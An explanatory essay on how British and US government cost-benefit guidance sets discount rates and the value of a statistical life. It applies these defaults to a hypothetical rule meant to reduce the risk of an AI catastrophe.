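# Government cost-benefit guidance and the valuation of AI catastrophe

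## How governments weigh future risks in money

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by expressing its good and bad effects in money and comparing the totals. Governments that rely on it publish guidance so that every department does the calculations the same way. The guidance covers which effects to count, how much less weight to give an effect in thirty years than one tomorrow, and what value to put on preventing a death. A number in the guidance that analysts must use unless they can justify another is called a default. People who study the risk of an AI catastrophe (an event in which AI causes the deaths of millions of people or more, up to human extinction) often use these defaults in their own estimates, and the choice of default can change those estimates greatly.

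### Who has to follow the guidance

Britain's cost-benefit guidance is *The Green Book (2026)*, published by HM Treasury, the finance ministry. The Treasury requires government departments and their agencies to follow it for proposals involving significant public spending, and expects them to use it for new regulations too. The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, and charities bidding for central government money may also have to comply with it. France, the Netherlands and the European Commission have their own guidance.

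Since 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees this work and writes the guidance for it, Circular A-4. Agencies send their assessments of "significant" rules to a unit inside OMB for review. A February 2025 order extended that review to independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which presidents had mostly left alone (Federal Register, 2025).

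Governments everywhere follow much the same procedure. In the British version, analysts list the options and compare each with "business as usual", which is what would happen if the government did nothing new. They put a price on whatever effects they can, remove inflation, and then raise the costs and lower the benefits a little, because appraisals have long been too optimistic. They discount future costs and benefits, then subtract costs from benefits. Finally, they change the main assumptions one at a time to find "switching values", the points at which the option stops being worth the money. This last step matters more than usual for a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure the probability that the rule is supposed to lower.

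Neither government bases its decision on the resulting number alone. HM Treasury has officials weigh it alongside effects that nobody could price, the risks, the cost to the public purse, and who gains and who loses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* similarly describes the analysis as generally one of several inputs to US decisions.

Nobody outside government has to follow this guidance. A university economist or think-tank researcher who wants to know whether an AI safety rule is worth its cost could choose a discount rate on philosophical grounds and take a monetary value for a life from the research literature. Many use the official figures instead because officials already use them, so discussion of the estimate can focus on AI rather than the author's ethics. The result can also be compared with what the same government has accepted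 for road safety or clean air.

Applying these numbers to an AI catastrophe is risky because officials chose them with roads, hospitals and pollution limits in mind. Projects like those barely change how rich a country is, while an AI catastrophe would change it a great deal. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) advise against relying too heavily on a simple central schedule of discount rates for the largest projects. They want analysts to work out the effect of those projects on people's welfare directly.

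### Present value

Discounting turns a future sum into its present value, which is what that future cost or benefit is worth today. The formula is short:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

B is the benefit (or cost), t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the value of future effects shrinks.

Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation, though people often confuse the two. In a brief on discounting, the Biden White House gave the example of a project that will yield $103 in a year, during which prices rise by 3 percent. Adjusting for inflation leaves $100 of real purchasing power. Discounting that $100 at 2 percent then gives a value of about $98 today.

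The choice of discount rate hardly matters over one year, but over decades it can decide the result of an analysis because discounting compounds. The same brief uses the example of the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. Girls receive it at about age 10, and it prevents cancers that doctors typically diagnose at about 50. The brief puts the average benefit per vaccinated girl at roughly $4,500, arriving 40 years after the injection. That benefit is worth about $300 today at 7 percent, $1,380 at 3 percent, and $2,040 at 2 percent. The White House chose this example while defending a new, lower rate, and the 40-year delay makes a high rate look especially bad. The arithmetic is still correct, and the gap between rates grows with time. A benefit 100 years away is worth about 120 times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent.

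The discount rate can also vary with time. British guidance has long used a lower rate for the far future than for the first 30 years because nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. For a benefit ten years away, averaging the two present values gives the same result as a single rate of about 3.5 percent. For a benefit a hundred years away, the present value at 7 percent is almost zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case, and the equivalent single rate is about 1.7 percent. Uncertainty about the rate therefore lowers the effective rate, and the reduction is larger for benefits further in the future.

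### Two ways of choosing the rate

Economists have two main ways of arriving at r, and they start from different questions.

One way to set a discount rate is to use the social opportunity cost rate, which HM Treasury defines as the return one would expect on funds left in the private sector instead of raised through borrowing or tax. If £100 in private hands would grow at 7 percent a year, it would be worth about £760 in 30 years. A public project that turned the same £100 into £300 over that period would leave the country poorer than if the money had stayed in private hands.

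The other approach bases the rate on how much a society should value consumption now against consumption later. This is called a social time preference rate. On this view the market return is irrelevant, or at most a piece of evidence, because the government wants to maximise people's wellbeing over time, not the size of a fund. Britain used opportunity cost until 2003 and has used time preference since. When the Treasury reopened the question in December 2025, the research centre CETEx urged it to stay with time preference in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom report that most of the people they surveyed agreed.

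The disagreement is largely about what would have happened to the money otherwise. The £760 is a fair comparison only if the taxpayer would have invested the £100, reinvested every return for 30 years, and passed the proceeds to the people the public project would have helped. If the taxpayer would have spent it on holidays, the government has displaced consumption, and the relevant comparison is between consumption now and consumption later. Most public spending displaces some investment and some consumption.

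Discount rates based on opportunity cost have the advantage that they can be looked up, but they depend on the market chosen. Freeman and Groom read a rate of slightly over 2 percent from inflation-linked British government bonds in June 2026. The 7 percent rate in US guidance, meant for regulations that displace private capital, is also based on opportunity cost. A benefit 30 years away is worth more than four times as much today at the lower rate as at the higher one.

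### The Ramsey rule

The usual recipe for a time preference rate is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on the economics of saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + μg

The growth rate, g, is the expected yearly growth of real consumption per person. At 2 percent a year, people in 35 years will consume twice as much as people do now, so an extra pound will do less for them than for us, just as £20 means less to a surgeon than to a student. How much less depends on μ, the elasticity of marginal utility. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra pound is divided by 2 to the power μ. A pound that arrives in 35 years is then worth 50 pence if μ is 1 and about 35 pence if μ is 1.5. If μ were zero, a pound would be worth the same to everybody, however rich they were.

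The remaining term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight given to future wellbeing only because it is in the future. At 0.5 percent a year, it removes another 16 percent over 35 years, reducing the 50 pence to 42. Adding the terms first gives the same answer. The discount rate is 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 percent, and a pound discounted at that rate for 35 years is worth 42 pence.

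HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the February edition of the British guidance, used those values and added one percentage point for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5 percent. The Treasury has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent, according to a November announcement by the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

The three terms have very different kinds of support. Growth, g, is a forecast, which may be wrong but can be tested over time. If people were going to become poorer, g would be negative, an extra pound in the future would be worth more than one today, and the μg term would lower the discount rate instead of raising it.

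The elasticity, μ, partly depends on evidence about how fast money loses its value as people get richer. Researchers have tried to estimate this, and HM Treasury cites results of 1.3 and 1.5 next to its own 1.0. But μ also expresses how much one minds inequality, since the reasoning for giving a pound less weight when it goes to a rich future generation also applies to a rich person today. Yet when Freeman and Groom reported in June 2026, the Treasury's analysts were using different values for the two comparisons, 1 between generations and 1.3 between rich and poor people alive at the same time.

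The sharpest ethical dispute is over pure time preference, which HM Treasury describes as society's "impatience". Most people are impatient about their own lives, and a government that answers to its citizens has some reason to reflect that. Over long periods, however, the people who wait are not the people who were impatient. The Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, concluded that applying pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a policy moves wealth irreversibly from future people to present ones. In response, the Treasury kept the rate of pure time preference, δ, at 0.5 percent but had analysts repeat the calculation with δ at zero for any appraisal that looked more than 50 years ahead. At the February 2026 rates, including the 0.5 percent reduces the value of a benefit 100 years away by about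 a third.

Freeman and Groom do not settle the disagreement over δ. They note that some accounts of welfare set it at zero and treat fairness separately, that others make it positive, and that there are few good estimates of what the public thinks. They also warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, because it is a simplification that makes estimation possible. They would check its result against bond yields, surveys and other governments' guidelines before using it.

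### The value of a statistical life

Governments must express a benefit in money before they can discount it. Most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is avoided deaths, which governments price using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

Suppose that people will on average pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. A group of 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million for a measure that saves, on average, one of them. The $10 million figure summarises how people trade money against small risks. It is not the price of a particular person's life or a sum for which anyone has agreed to die. Researchers infer the trade-off from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs or from surveys.

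As people get richer, they will pay more for safety, so the VSL in 30 years should be higher than today's. Analysts can allow for this by raising the VSL over time or by using a lower discount rate. In the February 2026 edition, HM Treasury used a lower rate, discounting effects on health and life at 1.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom would rather raise the VSL by about 2 percent a year and discount at the standard rate. The two methods give almost the same result. Applying the standard rate to a VSL that never grows gives a much smaller figure, and an analyst can accidentally do this by borrowing one default without the other that goes with it.

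### Value choices and an example rule

Some of these settings are questions of fact, even if the facts are hard to get. Others are value choices, on which two people could disagree while agreeing on all the facts. Two economists with identical forecasts for the next century can still differ on δ, and no further data would require either to change their mind. Growth is a question of fact, and μ is partly a value choice.

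Value choices also appear outside the formulas. HM Treasury defines the social value of a proposal as the value it brings to residents of the United Kingdom. Two analysts who agree on how many people an AI catastrophe would kill, and where, could estimate very different benefits for a British rule if only one of them accepts that definition. Each of the following sections examines where an official default or practice contains a choice of this kind.

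The defaults are easier to compare when applied to the same case. The example rule is a made-up regulation, and its round numbers are not estimates of anything real. It costs $20 billion, all of it today, and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe in year 30 by one in a thousand. The catastrophe would kill 10 million people.

One thousandth of 10 million is 10,000, so the rule averts 10,000 expected deaths. The actual outcome would be either no deaths or 10 million, and treating a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths is a value choice, though a standard one. At an illustrative value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, averting 10,000 expected deaths is worth $100 billion before discounting.

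## The 7 percent discount rate in US regulatory analysis

A US agency proposing the example rule would have to discount its $100 billion benefit at both 7 percent and 3 percent. OMB has asked for both rates since 2003, except for a short period between 2023, when the Biden administration revised the guidance, and 2025, when the Trump administration restored the earlier version. At 7 percent the benefit is worth $13.1 billion today, less than the $20 billion cost, so the rule fails. At 3 percent it is worth $41.2 billion and the rule passes easily. The break-even rate is about 5.5 percent.

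At a 7 percent discount rate, the rule would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in a thousand to cover its cost, and at 3 percent by about 0.5 in a thousand. Nobody can estimate the effect of an AI rule precisely enough to tell these apart, so the choice of rate can easily determine whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test.

### From 10 percent to 7

OMB's general instructions on discounting are in Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes of all kinds. According to Freeman and Groom, the first version, from 1969, tied the rate to the yield on government bonds, which put it below 5 percent. By 1972 OMB had switched to an opportunity cost rate of 10 percent after inflation, its estimate of the average pre-tax return on private investment.

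OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) replaced the 10 percent rate with 7 percent, which OMB described as roughly what an average private investment had earned before tax in recent years. OMB promised to update the figure if that return changed significantly. The White House's *Budget Assumptions* (2024) shows 7 percent for every year from 1992 to 2022. Over those years, the real interest rate that OMB assumed for 30-year government bonds fell from 3.8 percent to 0.5 percent.

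Parts of the government never used 7 percent. For investments that only save the government money, such as better heating in a federal building, OMB told agencies to use the Treasury's borrowing rate. Congress had already tied the rate for dams and other water projects to Treasury yields in 1974. The Congressional Research Service (2016) put that rate at 3.125 percent for fiscal year 2016, when most federal programmes were using 7 percent. A benefit 30 years away was therefore worth about three times as much for a levee as for a highway.

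The 3 percent rate entered regulatory analysis in 2000, according to *The Discount Rate for Public Policy over the Distant Future* (Li and Pizer, 2018). Circular A-4 (OMB, 2003) made 3 and 7 percent the standard rates for proposed rules that agencies submitted after the end of 2003. The 7 percent rate is for rules that mainly displace private investment, and the 3 percent rate is for rules that mainly displace consumption. Agencies report results at both, and may add a higher rate for rules that displace especially profitable investment or a lower one for rules that affect later generations.

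OMB based the 3 percent rate on the average real yield on 10-year Treasury securities over the previous 30 years, which it used as a market measure of social time preference. This is a pre-tax figure, so savers who pay tax on their interest keep less. Freeman and Groom point out that data from before 1975 still help to set the US rate, while nothing that has happened in the economy since 2003 affects it.

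Reporting two numbers gives officials wide discretion over which to emphasise. The Obama administration's 2015 analysis of the Clean Power Plan, a rule limiting carbon emissions from power stations, used 3 percent for its central estimate of the climate benefits. When the Trump administration proposed repealing the rule in 2017, it gave 3 and 7 percent equal weight. Li and Pizer calculate that taking the midpoint of the two results cut the estimated climate benefits by more than 40 percent. The midpoint for the example rule is $27.2 billion, which is enough for it to pass.

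### How OMB estimated the return on capital

OMB adopted the rate in 1992 and published its supporting calculation 11 years later, in an appendix to *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003), a report to Congress. For each year from 1947 to 2001, OMB divided the income from private capital by the value of that capital. The income included corporate profits, interest and rent, and the taxes on them. It also included part of the earnings of the self-employed, because those earnings come partly from their equipment and premises. The capital included homes and other buildings, machinery, inventories and land.

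In 2001 the income was $2,037 billion and the capital $30,214 billion, a return of 6.7 percent. The average over the whole period was also 6.7 percent, which OMB rounded to 7. The yearly return varied little, from a low of 5.2 percent in the early 1980s to a high of 8.3 percent in 1965. For corporations alone the average was 9.1 percent. Someone who thinks a rule would mainly displace corporate investment could argue for that higher rate, at which the example rule's benefit falls to $7.3 billion.

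The calculation gives the average return on all existing capital. A regulation displaces new investment, so the relevant number is what the next dollar invested would have earned, which could be lower than the average if businesses take their best opportunities first.

### The case for 7 percent

Suppose AI developers pay the $20 billion and would otherwise have invested it in data centres earning 7 percent a year before tax. If all the earnings were reinvested, the $20 billion would grow to $152 billion in 30 years. At $10 million per death averted, that would be enough to prevent about 15,200 deaths, compared with the 10,000 the rule prevents. OMB answered objections to discounting lives this way in 2003, arguing that money spent on safety now could instead earn a return and save more lives later.

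Defenders of the rate deliberately measure the return before tax. The owner of a data centre keeps only part of the 7 percent, but the rest goes to taxes that pay for public services, so the country loses the whole return when the investment does not happen.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected when OMB's 2003 draft allowed rates as low as 1 percent for rules with very long-run effects. It warned that agencies would justify projects with tiny returns and displace the private investment that drives growth. The academic economists Burgess and Zerbe have recommended 6 to 8 percent on opportunity-cost grounds, according to their critics Moore, Boardman and Vining in *More appropriate discounting* (2013). Canada and Australia also use 7 percent. Canada's 2007 guide recommended 8 percent, which Li and Pizer describe as a weighted average of the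 return on capital, the after-tax return on savings and the cost of borrowing abroad.

Which discount rate suits a rule on AI depends partly on who would bear the cost. AI companies invest heavily, which seems to favour 7 percent. But if they passed the cost on to their customers, much of it would come out of household consumption, and OMB's own reasoning would then favour 3 percent.

### What the 7 percent contains

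Part of the return on private capital compensates investors for risk. They demand a higher return from a factory than from a government bond because the factory may fail. OMB wrote in 1992 that private buyers of government assets discount future earnings at more than the Treasury rate, partly because of the cost of bearing risk. Li and Pizer think risk probably explains some of the gap between 3 and 7 percent. They doubt that taxes explain all of it, since not all capital is subject to corporate tax and savers can shelter income in retirement accounts.

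OMB told analysts in the same circular that changing the discount rate is generally the wrong way to allow for a particular project's risks. Yet using 7 percent applies the average risk premium of American business to a project, whether or not its risks are similar. A later section covers the French and Dutch guidance on how far the rate should depend on a project's own risk.

Market power also raises the measured return. OMB's analysts counted all profits as income from capital, so the 6.7 percent includes the extra profit companies make when they face little competition. That profit comes partly from customers paying higher prices, and the country does not lose it in the same way when an investment is not made. Nobody in the 2003 exchange estimated the size of this effect.

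Pollution has a similar effect, because a factory's profits do not reflect the harm its smoke does to other people. Mark Eads of the Environmental Protection Agency made this point in his comments on the 2003 draft. OMB answered that he had not shown the harm would reduce the 7 percent by much. Another reviewer, Milton Weinstein of the Harvard School of Public Health, called 7 percent too high and recommended 2.5 to 3 percent. OMB suggested that recent stock market losses had influenced him, and pointed to its 55 years of data.

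OMB's data support a before-tax return of about 7 percent, but they don't show how much of that return is a reward for waiting, which is the part needed to set a discount rate for a safety rule.

### The shadow price of capital

An analyst can also account for displaced investment without raising the discount rate. If households earn 3 percent on their savings while capital earns 7 percent, a dollar of lost investment costs households more than a dollar of lost consumption. The shadow price of capital is the value of a dollar of investment in dollars of consumption. The analyst multiplies the displaced investment by this price to convert it into consumption, then discounts everything at the consumption rate. *Discounting for Public Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a brief from Resources for the Future, traces this approach to a 1975 paper by the economist David Bradford.

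In the simplest case, a dollar of investment pays seven cents a year for ever and its owner spends each payment. At 3 percent, that stream of payments is worth 0.07 / 0.03, or $2.33, so the shadow price is 2.33. Li and Pizer use a more general formula, in which capital wears out and owners reinvest some of what they earn:

v = (1 − s)(i + d) / (c + d − s(i + d))

Here v is the shadow price, i is the return on investment, c is the consumption rate, d is the share of capital that wears out each year, and s is the share of gross earnings that owners reinvest. The numerator is the consumption that a dollar of capital provides in a year. The denominator is the consumption rate, adjusted for how fast the capital grows or shrinks. If i and c are equal, v is 1 and no correction is needed.

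Li and Pizer treat 2.33 as a ceiling because a higher value would require so much reinvestment that a small addition to the capital stock would keep growing forever, which they think is unreasonable for a stable economy. They prefer a value of about 1.5, which comes from a standard growth model in which owners reinvest about 23 percent of gross earnings.

If the whole $20 billion displaces investment, a shadow price of 1.5 raises the cost of the example rule to $30 billion of consumption. The benefit at 3 percent is $41.2 billion, so the rule passes. It fails only if the shadow price is above 2.06. Even at the ceiling of 2.33, it passes if a little more than a fifth of the cost falls on consumption.

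In 1992 OMB called the shadow price the "analytically preferred" approach, but required agencies to get its agreement before using it instead of the standard rate. In 2003 A. Myrick Freeman III of Bowdoin College urged OMB to adopt it, while James Hammitt of Harvard thought it was not yet ready for routine use. OMB agreed that it was more accurate in principle but declined to adopt it as the general approach. Li and Pizer (2021) reply in *Discounting for Public Benefit-Cost Analysis* that a shadow price is no harder to find than the 3 and 7 percent rates. They argue that OMB's two rates already imply the ceiling of 2.33, which is 7 divided by 3.

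### Why the right rate falls over long horizons

A shadow price raises the cost of a rule once, however long the benefits take to arrive, while a higher discount rate reduces the benefits further with each year of delay. Using 7 percent in place of 3 percent is therefore the same as using 3 percent with a shadow price that grows with the delay. The implied shadow price is 1.04 for a benefit one year away, 3.1 after 30 years, 6.7 after 50 years and 45 after a century. But the displaced investment is the same whenever the benefits arrive.

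Li and Pizer turn this into a formula for the discount rate that gives the same answer as the shadow price for a benefit t years away:

r = (1 + c) × R^(1/t) − 1

R is the consumption value of a dollar of the rule's costs divided by the consumption value of a dollar of its benefits. If all the costs displace investment and all the benefits are consumption, R equals the shadow price. If all the costs fall on consumption and all the benefits go into investment, R is 1 divided by the shadow price. As t grows, R^(1/t) approaches 1, so the rate approaches c, the consumption rate.

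With a shadow price of 1.5, the possible rates range from 1.6 to 4.4 percent at 30 years, 2.1 to 3.8 percent at 50 years and 2.6 to 3.4 percent at 100 years. For a benefit one year away, the range is too wide to be useful, from about −30 percent to more than 50 percent. The top of the range falls below 7 percent after about 11 years at a shadow price of 1.5, and after about 22 years at the ceiling on the shadow price.

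| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Benefit of the example rule today | Benefit minus $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | US default, 1972–1991 | $5.7 billion | −$14.3 billion |
| 9.1% | Average return on corporate capital, 1947–2001 | $7.3 billion | −$12.7 billion |
| 7% | Circular A-4, displaced investment | $13.1 billion | −$6.9 billion |
| 4.4% | Top of Li and Pizer's range at 30 years | $27.5 billion | +$7.5 billion |
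| 3% | Circular A-4, displaced consumption | $41.2 billion | +$21.2 billion |
| 1.6% | Bottom of Li and Pizer's range at 30 years | $62.1 billion | +$42.1 billion |

The example rule thus passes throughout Li and Pizer's preferred range. At their ceiling, the range extends to about 6 percent, where the rule would fail, so their argument narrows the dispute but does not fully settle it.

Li and Pizer applied the method to climate policy, where the delays are longer. They estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $49 with a 3 percent rate and $5.90 with a 7 percent rate. With the shadow price of 1.5, the estimates run from $34 to $77. Newell, Pizer and Prest (2023), in *The Shadow Price of Capital*, reworked the 2015 analysis of the Clean Power Plan and found the plan's net benefits far less sensitive to displaced investment than they had appeared with the 7 percent rate.

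Li and Pizer use OMB's rates of 3 and 7 percent to stay close to federal practice, and they assume the returns are known with certainty. If the true consumption rate is 2 percent, their range moves down too.

### How defenders of opportunity cost reply

The main disagreement is about reinvestment. The $152 billion in the case for 7 percent depends on the assumption that owners reinvest everything, while Li and Pizer's lower shadow price depends on the assumption that people consume most of the earnings along the way. If owners reinvested half of a 7 percent return and consumed the rest, the capital would grow by 3.5 percent a year and the $20 billion would become $56 billion. Economists can study how much people reinvest, so evidence could in principle narrow this part of the dispute.

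Some critics of regulation have accepted half of Li and Pizer's case. In its 2023 *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute agreed that OMB should stop recommending 7 percent as a social discount rate. The institute still wanted agencies to count the opportunity cost of capital in full, but thought the draft's shadow prices of 1 and 1.2 were the wrong way to do it. It proposed a separate interest rate for displaced capital that depends on the return to investment and the fraction of that return that people reinvest.

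Li and Pizer cite a 2015 paper by Arnold Harberger and Glenn Jenkins that re-estimated the cost of capital and suggested a rate higher than 7 percent. Harberger's work in the 1970s had shaped the opportunity-cost approach.

### Applying a rate of return to deaths

At 7 percent, preventing one death today counts for as much as preventing 7.6 deaths in 30 years, 29 in 50 years or 868 in a century. At 3 percent the figures are 2.4, 4.4 and 19. Several commenters on the 2003 draft, including Senator Daniel Akaka and the Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling, accepted discounting money but doubted that it was appropriate to discount loss of life, arguing that a life cannot be put in a bank account to earn interest.

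In one of its three arguments for discounting future lives, OMB asked readers to compare a rule that saves 10,000 lives within 15 years with one that saves 10,000 lives in 50 years. Without discounting, the two look equally good, but OMB thought it was common sense to prefer the earlier one. This is a reasonable argument against a zero rate, but even a very small positive rate would favor the earlier rule.

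OMB also cited the Keeler-Cretin paradox, which two analysts at the RAND Corporation identified. If analysts discount costs faster than lives, any good lifesaving programme looks better the longer the government delays it. OMB concluded that agencies should discount lives and costs at the same rate. The paradox gives no reason to choose 3 percent over 7 percent as that rate. The argument also depends on a delayed programme saving as many lives, which may not be true of a rule against a catastrophe that could happen at any time.

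Only the remaining answer, that the money could earn a return and save more lives later, supports a rate as high as 7 percent. But this reinvestment is hypothetical, because the US government has no fund that takes the money saved by rejecting a safety rule, invests it for 30 years and spends the proceeds on preventing deaths. OMB's 1992 circular acknowledges that cost-benefit analysis in general is hypothetical in this way, since it rests on the idea that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

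The past return on capital, the amount of investment a rule displaces and the share of the return people reinvest are questions of fact. It is a value choice whether a return that might have gone to future people justifies giving their deaths less weight. OMB came close to saying so when it called time preference between generations "a matter of both economics and fairness". According to OMB, the Mercatus Center wanted market rates alone to settle the matter. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which has similar politics, later asked OMB to state plainly that choosing a social discount rate is a "normative policy choice".

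The result at 7 percent also depends on holding the value of a statistical life fixed for 30 years. If that value rises by 2 percent a year, as Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, the example rule's benefit in year 30 is $181 billion instead of $100 billion. Discounted at 7 percent, that benefit is worth $23.8 billion today, and the rule passes.

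## The US change to 2 percent in 2023 and its reversal in 2025

In November 2023, OMB dropped the 7 percent discount rate and made 2 percent the default for US regulations. President Trump ordered the return of the 7 percent rate less than fifteen months later. At 2 percent, the benefit of the example rule is worth $55.2 billion today, which exceeds the rule's cost by $35.2 billion.

### Where the 2 percent came from

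OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) bases the consumption rate on a 30-year average of real Treasury yields, as the 2003 version did. The new average covered 1993 to 2022, when interest rates were lower, and came to 1.7 percent. OMB proposed that rate in its April 2023 draft. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the move to 2 percent among the changes OMB made after public comment.

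The extra 0.3 points come from a different measure of inflation. OMB had calculated the 1.7 percent with the consumer price index. In the appendix that sets the rate, OMB (2023) switched to the index of personal consumption expenditures, which has risen more slowly. If prices rise more slowly, a bondholder's interest buys more, so the real return on the same bond is higher. The switch lowers the example rule's benefit from $60.3 billion to $55.2 billion.

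OMB called the yield on long-term government debt a "fair approximation" of the social rate of time preference, because people can save at that rate without risk. It promised to recalculate the figure every three years.

The 2 percent rate applied to every year up to 2079, after which the yearly rate fell in steps to 1.1 percent by 2164. OMB derived these rates by simulating 100,000 paths for interest rates. The trend in each path changes by a small random amount every year, so uncertainty about the rate grows with time, which lowers the effective rate. OMB did not let any path go below zero, which rules out the negative rates that the Ramsey rule could produce if people expected to become poorer.

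On this schedule, a benefit of $100 billion arriving in 2123 was worth $15.2 billion in 2023. It would have been worth $13.8 billion at a constant 2 percent, $5.2 billion at 3 percent and $115 million at 7 percent.

### Displaced investment and risk

OMB recommended using the shadow price of capital instead of the 7 percent rate for rules that displace a lot of investment, and suggested trying values of 1.0 and 1.2. The value of 1.0 suits an economy open to foreign capital, where a company that spends its funds on compliance can raise more abroad and still invest. The value of 1.2 assumes no foreign capital. If the whole cost of the example rule displaced investment, a shadow price of 1.2 would raise that cost to $24 billion, and the rule's benefits would still exceed it by $31.2 billion.

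The rule fails only if the shadow price is above 2.76. That is well over 1.2, but the simplest version of the formula gives 3.5 when capital earns 7 percent and the consumption rate is 2 percent. OMB's range is much lower partly because OMB attributed some of the 7 percent return to risk and market power. Anyone who rejects that attribution, or thinks owners reinvest more of their earnings, could still argue that the rule fails.

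OMB also wanted analysts to account for risk in the benefits instead of the discount rate, by converting an uncertain benefit into its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the people affected would value equally. One method uses a formula in which the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.4. The formula values a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half one's income at 1.6 times the expected loss, and the same chance of losing 90 percent at 4.2 times. As the loss approaches 100 percent, the formula implies that people would pay nearly everything to avoid even a tiny chance of it, so it stops giving plausible values for the worst catastrophes. It also covers only lost income, while agencies value deaths with the VSL.

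OMB wrote that it would be wrong to raise the discount rate for risk when a rule's benefits are largest when other things are going badly. Its example was pandemic preparedness, where properly accounting for risk has the same effect as lowering the rate. The same would probably apply to a rule to prevent AI catastrophe. Agencies could still adjust the rate for risk if they justified the adjustment and consulted OMB first.

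### Catastrophic, irreversible and distant effects

OMB's advice on catastrophes was brief and optional. In a footnote about how far ahead agencies should look, it wrote that an agency assessing a rule that might prevent a catastrophe "may" find it appropriate to count long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as near-term effects on the immediate victims. OMB did not specify there whether this includes people who would never be born because of the catastrophe.

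OMB also addressed cases where nobody knows how much a rule lowers the risk. It suggested that an agency with an estimate of the harm could calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the probability of that harm for the benefits to cover the costs. For the example rule at a 2 percent discount rate, the required reduction is 0.36 in a thousand. OMB warned agencies not to present such results as if they were certain that the benefits would cover the costs. It also told them not to leave out an effect just because the estimate is highly uncertain, though it asked for particular care with "highly speculative" effects.

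For irreversible harms, OMB suggested that agencies might use real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to decide later with better information. But OMB noted that delay can be especially harmful when a rule protects against irreversible harm. An analyst of an AI rule would have to compare what regulators might learn about the risk by waiting a few years with the chance of the catastrophe happening in that time.

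On very long-term effects, OMB wrote that comparing generations raises "special ethical considerations" because future people cannot take part in the decision. It reported, but did not adopt, the view that discounting the wellbeing of future generations is ethically impermissible. Even on that view, it thought discounting money was often appropriate if future people will be richer, or if there is some chance of a sufficiently catastrophic event. The chance of catastrophe is a reason to discount because a benefit is worth less if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. OMB did not estimate that chance, and its declining discount rates reflect only uncertainty about interest rates.

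### Income and nationality

The 2023 version also let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The weight for each group was its median income divided by the national median, raised to the power −1.4. A dollar counted as $2.64 for a household with half the median income and as 38 cents for one with twice the median. Agencies that used the weights also had to show the unweighted estimate.

OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to the VSL. Richer people are willing to pay more for safety, so giving everyone the same VSL already works like an income weight. In the example rule, the weights would therefore change only the cost. If the $20 billion cost fell on shareholders with twice the median income, it would count as $7.6 billion. If it fell on customers with half the median income, it would count as $52.8 billion, and the rule would barely pass at a 2 percent discount rate.

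How agencies treat effects abroad makes an even bigger difference. According to Hay and Xie (2023), the 2003 version told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and to report any others separately. In 2023 OMB kept that focus for many rules but listed cases in which agencies could count effects on foreigners living abroad in the main estimate. These included rules that might encourage other countries to regulate the same problem, and rules whose effects abroad are a useful guide to American interests, such as national security, that the analysis would otherwise miss. An agency that counted benefits abroad generally also had to count costs abroad.

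If the 10 million victims in the example were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4 percent would be in the United States. The rule would then avert 400 expected American deaths, worth $4 billion before discounting. If only those deaths count, the rule fails by a wide margin even without discounting. At a 2 percent discount rate, at least 36 percent of the victims would have to be American for the rule to pass. For a global catastrophe, the choice of whose deaths to count can matter more than the choice between discount rates of 2 and 7 percent.

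### The dispute over the revision

A group of economists thought the new discounting guidance would "substantially improve US regulatory analysis", according to a summary by OMB's regulatory review office, posted by the American Economic Association. They also saw uncertainty about future rates as a strong reason for a schedule of declining rates. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the office dropped the 7 percent rate to reflect advances in economic research. The change mattered most for long-lived harms. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent can by itself more than double the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

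The economist James Broughel, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, saw "no economic basis" for the draft's 1.7 percent. He argued that a society has no time preference for a bond yield to measure, because it is a collection of people with different values who live at different times. He thought using market data made an ethical question about the future look like a scientific one. Much of his argument applies equally to the 3 percent rate.

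The eight experts OMB asked to review the draft did not agree either. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist 2024) collects their comments. Joseph Aldy found a lower rate reasonable, but he, Cary Coglianese and Blomquist objected to using a single rate. Reporting two rates at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice. The counterargument is that the second rate should also be defensible, and many economists think 7 percent is not.

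Defenders of income weights point out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis has weights too, because it counts a dollar the same for everyone. This favours projects that benefit people with more money to spend. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many federal agencies could use income weights to overcome this bias against people on lower incomes.

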